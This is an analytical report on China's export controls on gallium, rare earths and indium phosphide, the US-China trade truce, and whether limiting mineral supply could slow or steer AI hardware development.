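Many countries have rare earth deposits, but the metals occur mixed together and are so alike chemically that they are very hard to separate. A plant dissolves the ore in acid and stirs the solution with an organic liquid that picks up some rare earths slightly more readily than others. Each pass improves the mixture only a little, so the plant repeats it hundreds of times in long rows of tanks. The process uses a great deal of acid and leaves salty waste water, and some ores also leave radioactive residue. The Australian company Lynas, which runs the largest separation plant outside China, has faced protests and licence conditions over that residue in Malaysia for more than a decade.

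Chinese authorities long tolerated this pollution and supported the industry with cheap credit and tax breaks. Competitors elsewhere closed, and their engineers and chemical suppliers moved to other work. Reopening a mine does not bring them back. MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine in California, sent much of its concentrate to China for refining until April 2025.

New refineries also have to compete with Chinese plants that paid off their construction costs years ago, and the world uses so little of some of these metals that a few plants can supply everyone.

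### Gallium from an alumina refinery

Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains roughly 50 grams of gallium per tonne, and a refinery that turns bauxite into alumina can recover it as a by-product:

1. The refinery dissolves crushed bauxite in hot caustic soda under pressure. The alumina dissolves, along with most of the gallium.
2. As the liquid cools, alumina crystallises and workers filter it off. The gallium stays in the liquid, which the refinery reuses on the next batch, so the concentration of gallium rises with each cycle.
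3. Operators divert some of the liquid through a resin that binds gallium.
4. They wash the gallium off the resin and run an electric current through the solution, which deposits crude metal. Specialist plants then purify it for chipmaking.

A refinery without the resin beds simply leaves the gallium in its liquid and its waste. Whether it installs them depends on how much the gallium would add to its income. The owners of an alumina refinery at Gramercy, Louisiana, which won US government backing in January 2026, plan to recover up to 50 tonnes of gallium a year alongside about a million tonnes of alumina. Assuming $350 a tonne for alumina and $300 a kilogram for gallium, which is close to the price before China's controls, the refinery's yearly sales would be:

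alumina: 1,000,000 tonnes × $350 = $350 million

gallium: 50,000 kilograms × $300 = $15 million

If the gallium price doubled, a refinery's total sales would rise by about 4 per cent, so no refinery would process more bauxite in response. A high price could persuade a refinery to install resin beds to extract gallium, but only if its owners expected the price to last for years, and China can lower the price at any time by issuing more export licences.

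Gallium is plentiful outside China. Refineries in other countries make around 55 million tonnes of alumina a year. At Gramercy's planned rate, they could recover about 2,750 tonnes of gallium, compared with the 760 tonnes that the US Geological Survey estimates the world produced in 2024. Some bauxite contains less gallium, but even a third of that amount would replace all of China's output.

China came to dominate gallium production because its government pushed aluminium companies to install equipment to recover the metal. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that Chinese output of crude gallium rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015. The price fell, and plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped recovering gallium between 2013 and 2016.

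Restricting gallium also costs China very little. At $300 a kilogram, the world's 2024 output would sell for $228 million, while China exports more than $3 trillion in goods a year. Congo, by contrast, depends heavily on the metals whose exports it restricts.

### Four rounds of controls

On 3 July 2023, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences, three days after the Netherlands published limits on exports of chipmaking machines. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), judged that the announcement appeared intended as a response to the chip controls that the United States and its allies had introduced since 2022. According to the IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium*, China classed the two metals as "advantageous resources"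 because it has so much of them compared with the rest of the world.

The licences covered 14 products, including gallium nitride and gallium arsenide wafers as well as raw metal. An exporter has to submit the sales contract, a technical specification, details of the buyer, and a certificate naming the final user and the purpose. Provincial officials pass the file to the ministry in Beijing. Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) put the process at about two months. The certificate shows Chinese officials which foreign factories depend on which Chinese refineries, information that is useful to them even when they approve every application.

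That October, China announced similar licences for graphite three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced new controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and the next day China's Ministry of Commerce issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). The notice bans all exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. It also bans sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", and subjects graphite to closer checks. Anyone in any country who passes the Chinese goods on to an American buyer is also liable.

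The 2025 controls began as a response to tariffs. On 4 February, as new American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect, the ministry required export licences for products made from tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. NTD's *China Issues New Mineral Export Controls After US Imposes Tariffs* reported that the rules took effect immediately, and the ministry described them as a matter of national security and non-proliferation. The IEA's *Decision to implement export controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium* (2025) lists the Chinese laws they are based on. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China added controls on seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and on magnets that contain them.

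| Chinese control | American measure that preceded it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences, August 2023 | Chip controls from October 2022, joined by allies in 2023 | In force |
| Ban on exports to US military users, December 2024 | Chip controls of 2 December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US, December 2024 | Chip controls of 2 December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
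| Licences for indium, tungsten and three other metals, February 2025 | Tariffs on China | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Global tariffs | In force |
| Rules on rare earths, batteries and foreign-made goods, October 2025 | Extension of export controls to subsidiaries, September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's mineral controls were not purely a reply to US chip controls, although both governments often discuss the two together. The February 2025 licence requirements followed a US tariff. They have probably hurt AI hardware more than any of the other mineral controls, because they cover the material for the lasers that connect servers.

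### The October 2025 rules

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Ten days later China published new controls that borrowed heavily from American law. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of three American rules, including one that treats companies 50 per cent owned by a listed firm as listed themselves.

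The broadest of the new controls, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), would require foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain magnets and sputtering targets from one foreign country to another. A sputtering target is a disc of metal that chip factories bombard with ions to coat a wafer with a thin film. A company would need a licence in any of these cases:

- The goods originally came from China.
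- A foreign factory made them from Chinese rare earths, using Chinese refining or magnet-making technology.
- A foreign factory made them, and Chinese rare earths on the ministry's list account for at least 0.1 per cent of their value.

The usual threshold in the equivalent American rule is 25 per cent. The Chinese threshold sounds as if it would catch everything, but because it is a share of value, it is kinder to expensive products. At $850 a kilogram for dysprosium, the price in Europe in May 2025, the weight of dysprosium needed to reach 0.1 per cent would be about:

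- 6 grams in a $5,000 motor module
- 350 grams in a $300,000 AI server
- 235 kilograms in a $200 million lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on wafers

A server's fans and disks contain far less than 350 grams of dysprosium, so finished servers would almost certainly fall below the threshold. Spare motors and magnet assemblies for chipmaking machines could easily exceed it. That would help to explain why the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, was preparing for trouble, as Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* reported. ASML was lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

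Under the notice, the ministry would normally refuse applications for foreign military users, for weapons, and for anything that could improve "potential military capabilities". It would decide case by case on goods for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials used to make these chips, and on goods for AI research with potential military uses.

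The 14-nanometre line closely follows the one the United States drew in 2022 when it restricted chipmaking in China. The clause would reach every factory that makes advanced accelerators. This includes TSMC's in Taiwan, because the Chinese word for "foreign" in the notice also covers Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao. The clause lets officials approve a shipment to these factories one month and delay it the next, but it does not ban supplies. An official could find potential military uses for almost any general-purpose AI model.

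The legal basis of China's controls suggests that Beijing did not write them entirely in the ten days after the Affiliates Rule. Geopolitechs traces the power over foreign-made goods to Article 49 of export control regulations that China published in October 2024, almost a year earlier. The Affiliates Rule may well have determined when China used that power.

Two other notices from the same day would make it harder to build refineries abroad. Notice 62 requires licences for Chinese rare earth technology and bars Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to foreign refining or magnet-making without permission, according to ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*. This help includes teaching, consulting and taking a job, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Notice 56 covers equipment and the chemicals used to separate rare earths.

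### The truce and what Washington gave for it

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and China suspended the October rules from 7 November. The parts of Notice 61 on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, so they have never taken effect.

Washington's main concession in the chip dispute was to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension until 10 January 2027, the same day that China's pause on the October rules ends. The suspension does not cover the older American controls on chips and equipment. Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that both governments also held back tariffs and that Washington extended its pause on measures against China's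 shipping industry. China in turn continued to suspend its port fees and its restrictions on some American companies.

In effect, each side withdrew its newest measures and kept its earlier controls. The trade was less even than it looked, because the Affiliates Rule had been in force for about six weeks, while the most far-reaching Chinese rules had not yet taken effect.

The leaders' September 2026 summit extended the truce by only two months. The two sides also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of goods and planned communication on AI, according to the Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). China then extended its suspension of new rare earth controls on 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later the ministry extended its pause on the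 gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

The ban on American military users has stayed in force throughout, as the state-run Global Times notes in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). American civilian buyers can import gallium again, but their Chinese suppliers still need a licence for each controlled product. A company that makes both radar components and data centre power chips may have trouble convincing officials that its gallium is for the chips.

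The truce could break down before January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### Prices and delays

China's licences, like Congo's cobalt quotas, raise prices abroad and hold them down at home. In November 2025 Reuters, citing Argus, reported that yttrium oxide cost up to $270 a kilogram in Europe, 4,400 per cent more than at the start of the year. In China it cost about $7. Yttrium is one of the seven rare earths that China put under licence that April, and chip factories use it in coatings that protect their machines from plasma. European prices for dysprosium and terbium roughly tripled within weeks of the April rules.

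At the November prices, a Chinese exporter could have made about $263,000 on a licence for 1,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide. Chinese manufacturers also benefit, because they buy the material at the domestic price and can sell finished products abroad. Pillsbury notes that electronic components and products made from controlled magnets don't need a rare earth licence. A fan maker in Shenzhen can therefore export its fans without that licence, while a competitor in Vietnam waits for permission to buy the magnets.

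Export permits can take months to obtain. AXT, a California company that makes semiconductor wafers in China, received its first permits to export indium phosphide in late June 2025, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. That was almost five months after the licence requirement began, well over twice Deloitte's estimate for a gallium application. AXT's indium phosphide revenue that quarter was only $3.6 million.

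### The indium phosphide shortage

As AI clusters grow, operators are replacing copper cables with optical links, and demand for the indium phosphide wafers used in the links' lasers has risen sharply. In the Reuters report *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, Chen and Mo (2026) found that the average price of a 6-inch wafer had risen 250 per cent since the controls began, to $5,000, which implies an earlier price of around $1,400.

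China produces more than 70 per cent of the world's newly refined indium but only about 10 per cent of finished indium phosphide wafers, according to Wang (2026), in *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers*. The 10 per cent probably counts only Chinese-owned firms, since AXT is the world's second-largest producer and makes most of its wafers in China, according to the Reuters report. AXT and Japan's Sumitomo Electric together make almost 80 per cent of the wafers, and another Japanese company, JX Advanced Metals, makes about 10 per cent, which leaves roughly 10 per cent for everyone else. Because AXT's factories are in China, Beijing's licences cover a much larger part of the market than Chinese companies own.

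Coherent, an American company that makes optical parts, buys from AXT. Its chief executive, Jim Anderson, travelled to Beijing with Trump's delegation for the May 2026 summit, partly to raise the licence delays. By late May China had begun approving a new batch of exports, although Han (2026), in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*, reported that suppliers found the relief limited. The timing is consistent with China using the licences as a bargaining tool, but the batch may already have been awaiting approval.

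By then the licences were no longer the main cause of the shortage. China had eased some of its controls on wafers by August, according to Liu (2026), in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*, yet the shortage remained severe because data centres were moving to faster optical links. AXT's results point the same way:

| Quarter | AXT's indium phosphide revenue |
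|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $3.6 million |
| July–September 2025 | $13.1 million |
| January–March 2026 | $13.6 million |
| April–June 2026 | $30.7 million |
| July–September 2026 | $54.3 million |

Higher prices explain some of that growth, but AXT was still rationing supply to all its customers in November 2026 and had a backlog of more than $500 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT's revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. In July, the American laser maker Lumentum was supplying about 30 per cent less than its customers wanted (James 2026, *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*), and it would have been short of wafers under any export rules.

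The licences still influence who gets the scarce wafers. AXT doesn't need a permit to sell inside China, and Chinese customers provided more than half of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Many of them make optical parts for data centres around the world. Some of the indium phosphide that foreign laser makers are waiting for probably reaches American data centres anyway, inside Chinese components, but the component makers earn the profit.

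### Rerouted metal and smuggled chips

After China banned antimony sales to the United States, American imports from other countries jumped. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American buyers had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, more than in almost the whole of the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony, and each had only one smelter. An American importer told Reuters that it received about 200 kilograms of gallium from China every month through other Asian countries, and that shippers labelled it as iron, zinc or art supplies.

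That one small importer brings in 2.4 tonnes of gallium a year, equal to about 12 per cent of the roughly 20 tonnes the United States uses. That total excludes wafers imported as finished parts, but a few such importers could make a ban expensive, unreliable and incomplete.

Smugglers also bring chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about this smuggling, but the middle figure is more than five times the number of A100s that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case over $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators, in which workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

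The two kinds of smuggling differ in ways that matter for enforcement:

| | Gallium and antimony leaving China | AI chips entering China |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that makes a difference | A few tonnes of gallium a year | Tens of thousands of chips |
| Can inspectors trace it? | Hardly, once someone has melted it | Yes, by serial number, if they find it |
| Does the buyer need the seller afterwards? | No | Often, for repairs and software |
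| Who polices the buyer? | Nobody, since importing the metal breaks no American law | Nobody in China, though American prosecutors pursue the sellers |

Gallium is easier to hide than chips, and its buyers need much less of it. China's ban therefore depends on deterring middlemen and Chinese exporters, and the authorities have run a campaign against the smuggling of strategic minerals since May 2025. American chip controls are more likely to catch a given shipment, but Chinese AI companies want so many chips that smugglers have a strong reason to keep trying. Neither control stops all smuggling, but both raise prices and make supply hard to plan around. How much a mineral cutoff would delay AI depends on how much metal data centres need and how long their stocks would last.

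### Building supply outside China

Stockpiling is the quickest defence, and it is cheap for by-product metals. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, a year's supply of gallium for the United States would cost about $20 million. In February 2026 the US government announced Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals for manufacturers, financed by a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank and nearly $2 billion in private money. The truce is a good time to fill such a reserve, if Chinese officials don't notice unusually large orders on the end-user certificates and refuse them.

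Gallium is also the easiest of these metals to produce elsewhere, because the refineries already exist. Alcoa and the Japanese trading company Sojitz plan to recover 100 tonnes a year in Western Australia with American, Australian and Japanese support. A Greek producer, Metlen, aims for 50 tonnes a year by 2028. Together with Gramercy, these projects would produce 200 tonnes a year, about a quarter of the world's 2024 output and ten times what the United States uses. The owners could abandon these plans if the price fell far enough.

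Investors in rare earth mines have reason to worry about a price collapse. In 2010 China cut its rare earth export quotas and stopped shipments to Japan during a maritime dispute. Prices soared, and investors put large sums into Molycorp, which then owned the Mountain Pass mine. Prices later collapsed, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. To prevent a repeat, in July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, the mine's present owner, a price floor of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price were $60, the government would pay the company $50 on each kilogram, or $50 million on 1,000 tonnes. If the price rose above $110, it would pay nothing. The guarantee shifts the risk of low prices from the owner to taxpayers, who could face a large bill in a long Chinese price war.

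The G7 countries formed a critical minerals production alliance in 2025 to back mines and refineries with investment and purchase commitments. In February 2026 Vice-President JD Vance proposed a trading bloc whose members would use tariffs to keep mineral prices above an agreed minimum. The tariffs would stop Chinese metal from undercutting members' refineries within the bloc. But members' magnet makers would pay more for materials than their Chinese competitors, so members might also have to protect the magnet makers, and then the car makers that buy from them.

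The rare earth projects on the IEA's list of announced projects include more mining capacity than refining or magnet-making capacity. By 2035, mines outside the leading producing country could supply nearly 50,000 tonnes a year, but planned refineries could process under 40,000 tonnes, mostly in Malaysia and the United States. Plants for making metals, alloys and magnets could handle only about 18,000. Unless companies build more of those plants, much of the new ore will still go to China to be made into magnets. If the October 2025 rules take effect in January, foreign refineries will also need Beijing's permission to hire the Chinese engineers who know the process best.

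Indium phosphide producers are expanding faster, but some of the new capacity is in China, which doesn't help buyers who want to avoid Chinese export licences. Coherent is doubling its wafer capacity in Texas this year and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. LandMark, a Taiwanese maker of optical materials, has signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo. China's Yunnan Germanium is raising its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year. AXT raised about $632 million from investors in April 2026, mainly to expand its Beijing factory, and Lumentum has paid it $43.5 million in advance to reserve wafers until the end of 2031. Lumentum will need Chinese export permits to receive those wafers outside China.

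## Whether mineral supply can slow or steer AI development

China's export licences kept gallium scarce and expensive abroad through 2025 and 2026, but technology companies continued to build data centres. A government that wanted to slow AI by withholding metal would therefore need to do more than raise the price. How much more depends on how much metal the hardware contains, how much buyers have in stock, what substitutes they can use, and whether they can take metal from other users.

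### What a tenfold price rise would add

Suppose an accelerator sells for P dollars and accounts for m grams of a metal that costs p dollars a gram. If the metal's price rises tenfold, its cost goes from mp to 10mp, so

added cost = 9mp

The mass m is uncertain for both tantalum and gallium, and the laboratory that dissolved an Nvidia A100 card found neither metal in it. The estimates here therefore use a low and a high mass, and they include each accelerator's share of the metal in the rest of the server. They also assume that P is $30,000.

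The low figure for tantalum comes from counting the capacitors in a server. An AI server may contain 50 to 100 or more tantalum capacitors, according to *How AI Infrastructure and Shifting EV Markets Are Reshaping Tantalum Capacitor Demand* (2026), an analyst's article on the website of the capacitor distributor TTI. If a server has eight accelerators and 100 capacitors containing 0.1 grams of tantalum each, the total is 1.25 grams per accelerator. This is high compared with the 0.3 grams that Schön and colleagues give for a whole standard server.

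The high figure comes from AI's share of the market. The TTI article cites an industry estimate that AI data centres took perhaps 8 to 12 per cent of world production of tantalum capacitors by late 2025. In the US Geological Survey summary *Tantalum*, Friedline (2026) estimates that mines produced 2,500 tonnes of the metal that year. If capacitors use a third of this and data centres installed ten million accelerators, a 12 per cent share works out at 10 grams per accelerator. That is eight times the figure from counting parts, which suggests that the industry estimate is too high or covers much more than servers.

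The low estimate for gallium, 0.1 grams per accelerator, is based on the amount in the transistors. A layer of gallium nitride five thousandths of a millimetre thick contains about 2.5 milligrams of gallium per square centimetre, so 0.1 grams allows generously for transistors and waste. The high estimate, 7.6 grams, is 10 per cent of 2024 output divided among ten million accelerators. The 10 per cent comes from the IEA's upper estimate of the share of today's supply that data centres could need in 2030.

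| Metal | m (grams) | p (dollars per gram) | Added cost, 9mp | Share of a $30,000 accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tantalum, low | 1.25 | 2.00 | $22.50 | 0.08 per cent |
| Tantalum, high | 10 | 2.00 | $180 | 0.6 per cent |
| Gallium, low | 0.1 | 2.35 | $2.12 | 0.007 per cent |
| Gallium, high | 7.6 | 2.35 | $161 | 0.5 per cent |

The gallium price is the European price of purified metal in May 2026, from SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe* (2026). SMM's *Supply Contraction Drives Up Tantalum Ore Prices* (2026) reports that tantalum ingots traded at 5,500 yuan a kilogram in February, or roughly $0.79 a gram. The table uses $2 a gram to allow for later price rises and the cost of making capacitor powder.

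Even on the highest estimate, the added cost is less than 1 per cent of the cost of an accelerator. A tenfold rise in the price of gallium would raise the cost of an accelerator by 10 per cent only if each one accounted for about 140 grams of the metal.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on concentration in the AI supply chain, explains that a 1 per cent rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1 per cent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Gallium's share of a chip's cost is close to zero, so a rise in its price barely affects the cost of the chip. The danger, Akimitsu argues, is that a factory may be unable to get the metal at all.

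Much as the arithmetic suggests, waits for tantalum capacitors have not closely followed the price of ore. TTI's analyst found that tantalum ore rose from about $55 a pound in 2024 to $115 in January 2026, while buyers still waited only 16 to 18 weeks for capacitors. In the shortage of 2021 to 2023 they waited up to 43 weeks, although ore was no more expensive. But the data stop before the sharpest part of the rise. *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears* reports that ore reached $200 to $210 a pound in the weeks after a landslide at Rubaya. Even before that jump, the analyst expected waits of 20 to 24 weeks by late 2026.

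### How long buyers could last

Suppose buyers hold enough metal for S months at their normal rate of use, and a cutoff removes a share L of their supply. Extra recycling makes up a share r, and users who redesign their products or go without reduce demand by a share u. The stock then runs out after

S ÷ (L − r − u) months

Buyers avoid a shortage only if their stock lasts at least the T months that new plants need to open. The table uses a stock of six months. The supply losses come from published figures, but the recycling and demand figures are illustrative.

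| Scenario | L | r | u | Gap | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubaya stops producing | 15% | 5% | 10% | 0 | Indefinitely |
| Congo and Rwanda stop exporting tantalum | 68% | 10% | 20% | 38% | 16 months |
| China's gallium exports fall as they did in 2025 | 94% | 10% | 20% | 64% | 9 months |

The 68 per cent is higher than the usual estimate because Friedline, using a government report, raised Congo's 2024 output to about half the world total. Rwanda's share also includes some ore smuggled from Congo, but this doesn't matter when both countries stop supplying ore.

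The gallium scenario has more or less happened. Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, found that China's exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal, fell by 94 per cent in 2025 and had not recovered by the following spring. Prices outside China more than tripled from the start of 2025, to a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026. By the formula, a six-month stock would have run out in the autumn of 2025, but the paper describes no chip or server factory that had to stop. Buyers may have held larger stocks, smugglers certainly brought in some metal, and Chinese factories could still export finished parts that contain gallium.

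Recycling also helped, though it can't replace new metal for long. American imports of gallium rose sharply in 2025, mostly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia. These countries don't produce new gallium but recover it from the waste of semiconductor plants. Most of the gallium in that waste originally came from China, and plants that process less gallium also produce less waste. Refiners can recycle tantalum from a wider range of sources, including cutting tools and heat-resistant alloys. Friedline estimates that recycled tantalum makes up as much as 30 per cent of what American processors use.

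New supply takes much longer to develop for some minerals than for others. Building a mine at a known deposit takes four to five years, according to Akimitsu, and going from discovery to production takes a decade or more. Gallium needs only a recovery circuit at an operating alumina refinery. Even so, Powers-Riggs and colleagues expect the plants now under way outside China to reach full capacity no earlier than mid-2027.

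The formula also gives the stock a country would need to cover the wait for new supply, which is T × (L − r − u). If a new gallium plant takes two years to build, the country would need 24 × 0.64, or about 15 months' use. The United States consumes roughly 20 tonnes a year, so it would need about 26 tonnes, worth $47 million at the record price. A large technology company could easily afford this. But Powers-Riggs and colleagues warn that buying for a stockpile after a shortage has begun raises prices and worsens the shortage.

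### Substitutes can run short together

The best-known substitution in this hardware is replacing tantalum capacitors with ceramic ones. Many ceramic capacitors lose some of their capacitance when a voltage is applied, so an engineer may need several to replace one tantalum capacitor, and must then find room for them and retest the board. Friedline also lists aluminium and niobium capacitors as alternatives, and all three involve some loss of performance or extra cost.

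Some designers switched from ceramic to tantalum capacitors during a ceramic shortage in 2018, and the wait for certain tantalum parts reached about 39 weeks.

Demand from AI servers has made ceramic capacitors scarce again in 2026. Wang (2026), in *AI server demand revives long-term MLCC supply agreements as shortages intensify*, reports that customers are again signing long-term supply agreements for them. Yu (2026), in *AI server boom reshapes MLCC pricing as capacity shifts upmarket*, reports that manufacturers have moved capacity to the high-end parts that servers need and raised prices on a much wider range of parts. Wang (2026), in *Yageo to raise capacitor prices*, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Yageo expected AI demand and higher raw material costs to justify price increases in the second half of the year. A data centre operator who lost access to tantalum would therefore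 be competing for ceramic capacitors during a shortage.

Gallium has no substitute as a material, according to Akimitsu, but engineers can replace some of the parts that contain it. Server power supplies used silicon transistors before gallium nitride became common and could use them again, though they would waste more electricity. Lasers are much harder to replace, because silicon emits almost no light.

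Buyers more often cut their use of a metal than stop using it. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, Akimitsu notes, but there has been no general switch to aluminium, which analysts long expected at a ratio of three. By contrast, the US Department of Energy estimated that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare earths in certain magnets by about 43 per cent. A realistic u in the formula is therefore a modest saving spread over many users, which takes time to reach.

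### Who goes without

In a shortage, the metal goes to whoever will pay the most, and AI companies can pay a great deal. If a manufacturer couldn't sell a $30,000 accelerator for lack of 1.25 grams of tantalum, it would pay hundreds of dollars for that amount. A company that makes cutting tools out of tantalum carbide would have stopped taking orders long before the price got that high.

AI companies' budgets are also very large compared with the mineral markets. Argus reports planned capital spending for 2026 of $175 billion to $185 billion at Alphabet, $115 billion to $135 billion at Meta and up to $200 billion at Amazon. One per cent of the combined total is about $5 billion, while the world's annual output of tantalum ore would cost about $1.4 billion at $205 a pound. A trader told Argus that less than 1 per cent of AI spending would be more than the capacitor market had ever seen.

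In a shortage, electronics makers with thin margins would lose out first, and so might power companies. Data centres are likely to outcompete the energy industry for scarce materials in the short term, according to Latitude Media. Amanda Van Dyke, who runs a critical minerals research platform, told the publication that about half of the physical materials in an AI data centre go into its power infrastructure. A data centre that takes copper from the companies building its grid connection may then have to wait for electricity.

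AI companies would find it harder to outbid armies. One THAAD missile defence battery contains roughly 77 kilograms of gallium. At the record price, that gallium would cost about $142,000, a tiny fraction of the battery's cost. Governments can also order suppliers to serve the military first.

Money does least to relieve shortages of specially purified grades. Chipmakers use gallium that is at least 99.9999 per cent pure, and only a few plants can refine it that far. A higher bid can take purified gallium from another buyer, but it can't make crude metal in a warehouse pure enough for a chip factory. Factories also have to test a new supplier's material before using it, which can take months. When laser makers ran short of indium phosphide wafers, even customers with plenty of money had to wait.

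Tantalum supply is also vulnerable between the mine and the capacitor. According to Friedline's figures, Australia supplied 64 per cent of American imports of tantalum ore and concentrate in 2021 to 2024, but China supplied 47 per cent of the imported metal and powder. A Chinese licence requirement for capacitor powder could hurt server makers sooner than a closure at Rubaya would. Germany, Kazakhstan and Thailand also sell tantalum metal and powder to the United States, so buyers would have other suppliers.

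### Four properties that make something governable

Slowing AI is a crude aim. A government might instead want to steer it, for instance by denying hardware to particular developers or by checking who is training large models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that policymakers can do this through computing hardware because it has four properties:

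- It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws megawatts of power.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and the machines that print them.

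Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the results. A single supplier gives 10,000, ten equal suppliers give 1,000, and American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The scores below are Akimitsu's, except the coltan score, which is calculated from Friedline's output figures for each country. High-bandwidth memory is the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns on chips.

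| | Coltan | Gallium | High-bandwidth memory | EUV machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large pits, but not bags | Refineries, but a year's American supply fits on one lorry | Factories, though the stacks are small | Yes, only a few hundred exist |
| Excludable | Barely, since armed groups and smugglers handle much of it | Only until the first sale abroad | Mostly, until a dealer resells it | Yes, buyers depend on the maker for parts and repairs |
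| Quantifiable | By weight, which has little relation to computing power | By weight, with the same drawback | Yes, by capacity and speed | Yes, by number and output |
| Concentration | About 3,300 by country, with many thousands of diggers | 9,804 by country | 4,174, with three makers | 10,000, with one maker |
| Used for AI | Perhaps 4 per cent of tantalum | Up to 10 per cent by 2030 | Mostly | Largely, along with phones and computers |

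EUV machines pass all four tests, and high-bandwidth memory does nearly as well. Gallium scores higher than memory on concentration but is much less useful for slowing or steering AI development, because officials lose track of it after the first sale. Coltan fails almost all the tests. Its concentration score looks high because of Congo's share of output, but Congo's government doesn't control the country's largest coltan mine.

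The last row is not among the four properties, and it matters most for a control aimed at AI alone. Sastry and colleagues could take it for granted, because they were writing about chips designed for AI. Minerals go into thousands of products. If data centres use a share a of a metal and outbid everyone else, then to deny them a fraction x of what they want, a government has to cut total supply by

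1 − a × (1 − x)

The IEA projects that data centres will account for at most 10 per cent of gallium demand. If AI companies can outbid other buyers, halving data centres' gallium supply would require cutting the world's supply by 95 per cent. For tantalum, where data centres' share is 4 per cent, the cut would have to be 98 per cent. Makers of radar, phones, cars and jet engines would lose nearly all their metal before AI companies ran short.

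End-user certificates are meant to solve this problem by stating the purpose of each shipment. China's suspended rules on rare earths, for example, would have let officials judge applications for advanced chips case by case. That could work against a factory that makes only AI chips, but TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars. Officials would also have to trust the certificate, since nothing in the metal shows where it ended up.

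A mineral control also works slowly, because it affects only new hardware. Cutting off gallium leaves existing servers running, whereas a cloud company can lock out a customer within minutes. The delay depends on how long accelerators last. Participants at a workshop described in *Summary Report* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) said GPUs often need replacing after two to three years. If that is right, a complete halt in production would shrink the world's stock by a third to a half in the first year, though operators would surely keep older chips running for longer.

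Participants in the workshop, held at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, wanted mineral-producing countries to have a say in how AI develops. They pointed to the African Union's AI strategy, which links ownership of raw materials to digital development. They also complained that AI researchers and mining researchers rarely read each other's work. They thought that rules for accountability existed but were not enforced. As an example of an effective tool, they cited the International Monetary Fund's threat to suspend a $300 million loan to Congo over an undisclosed contract.

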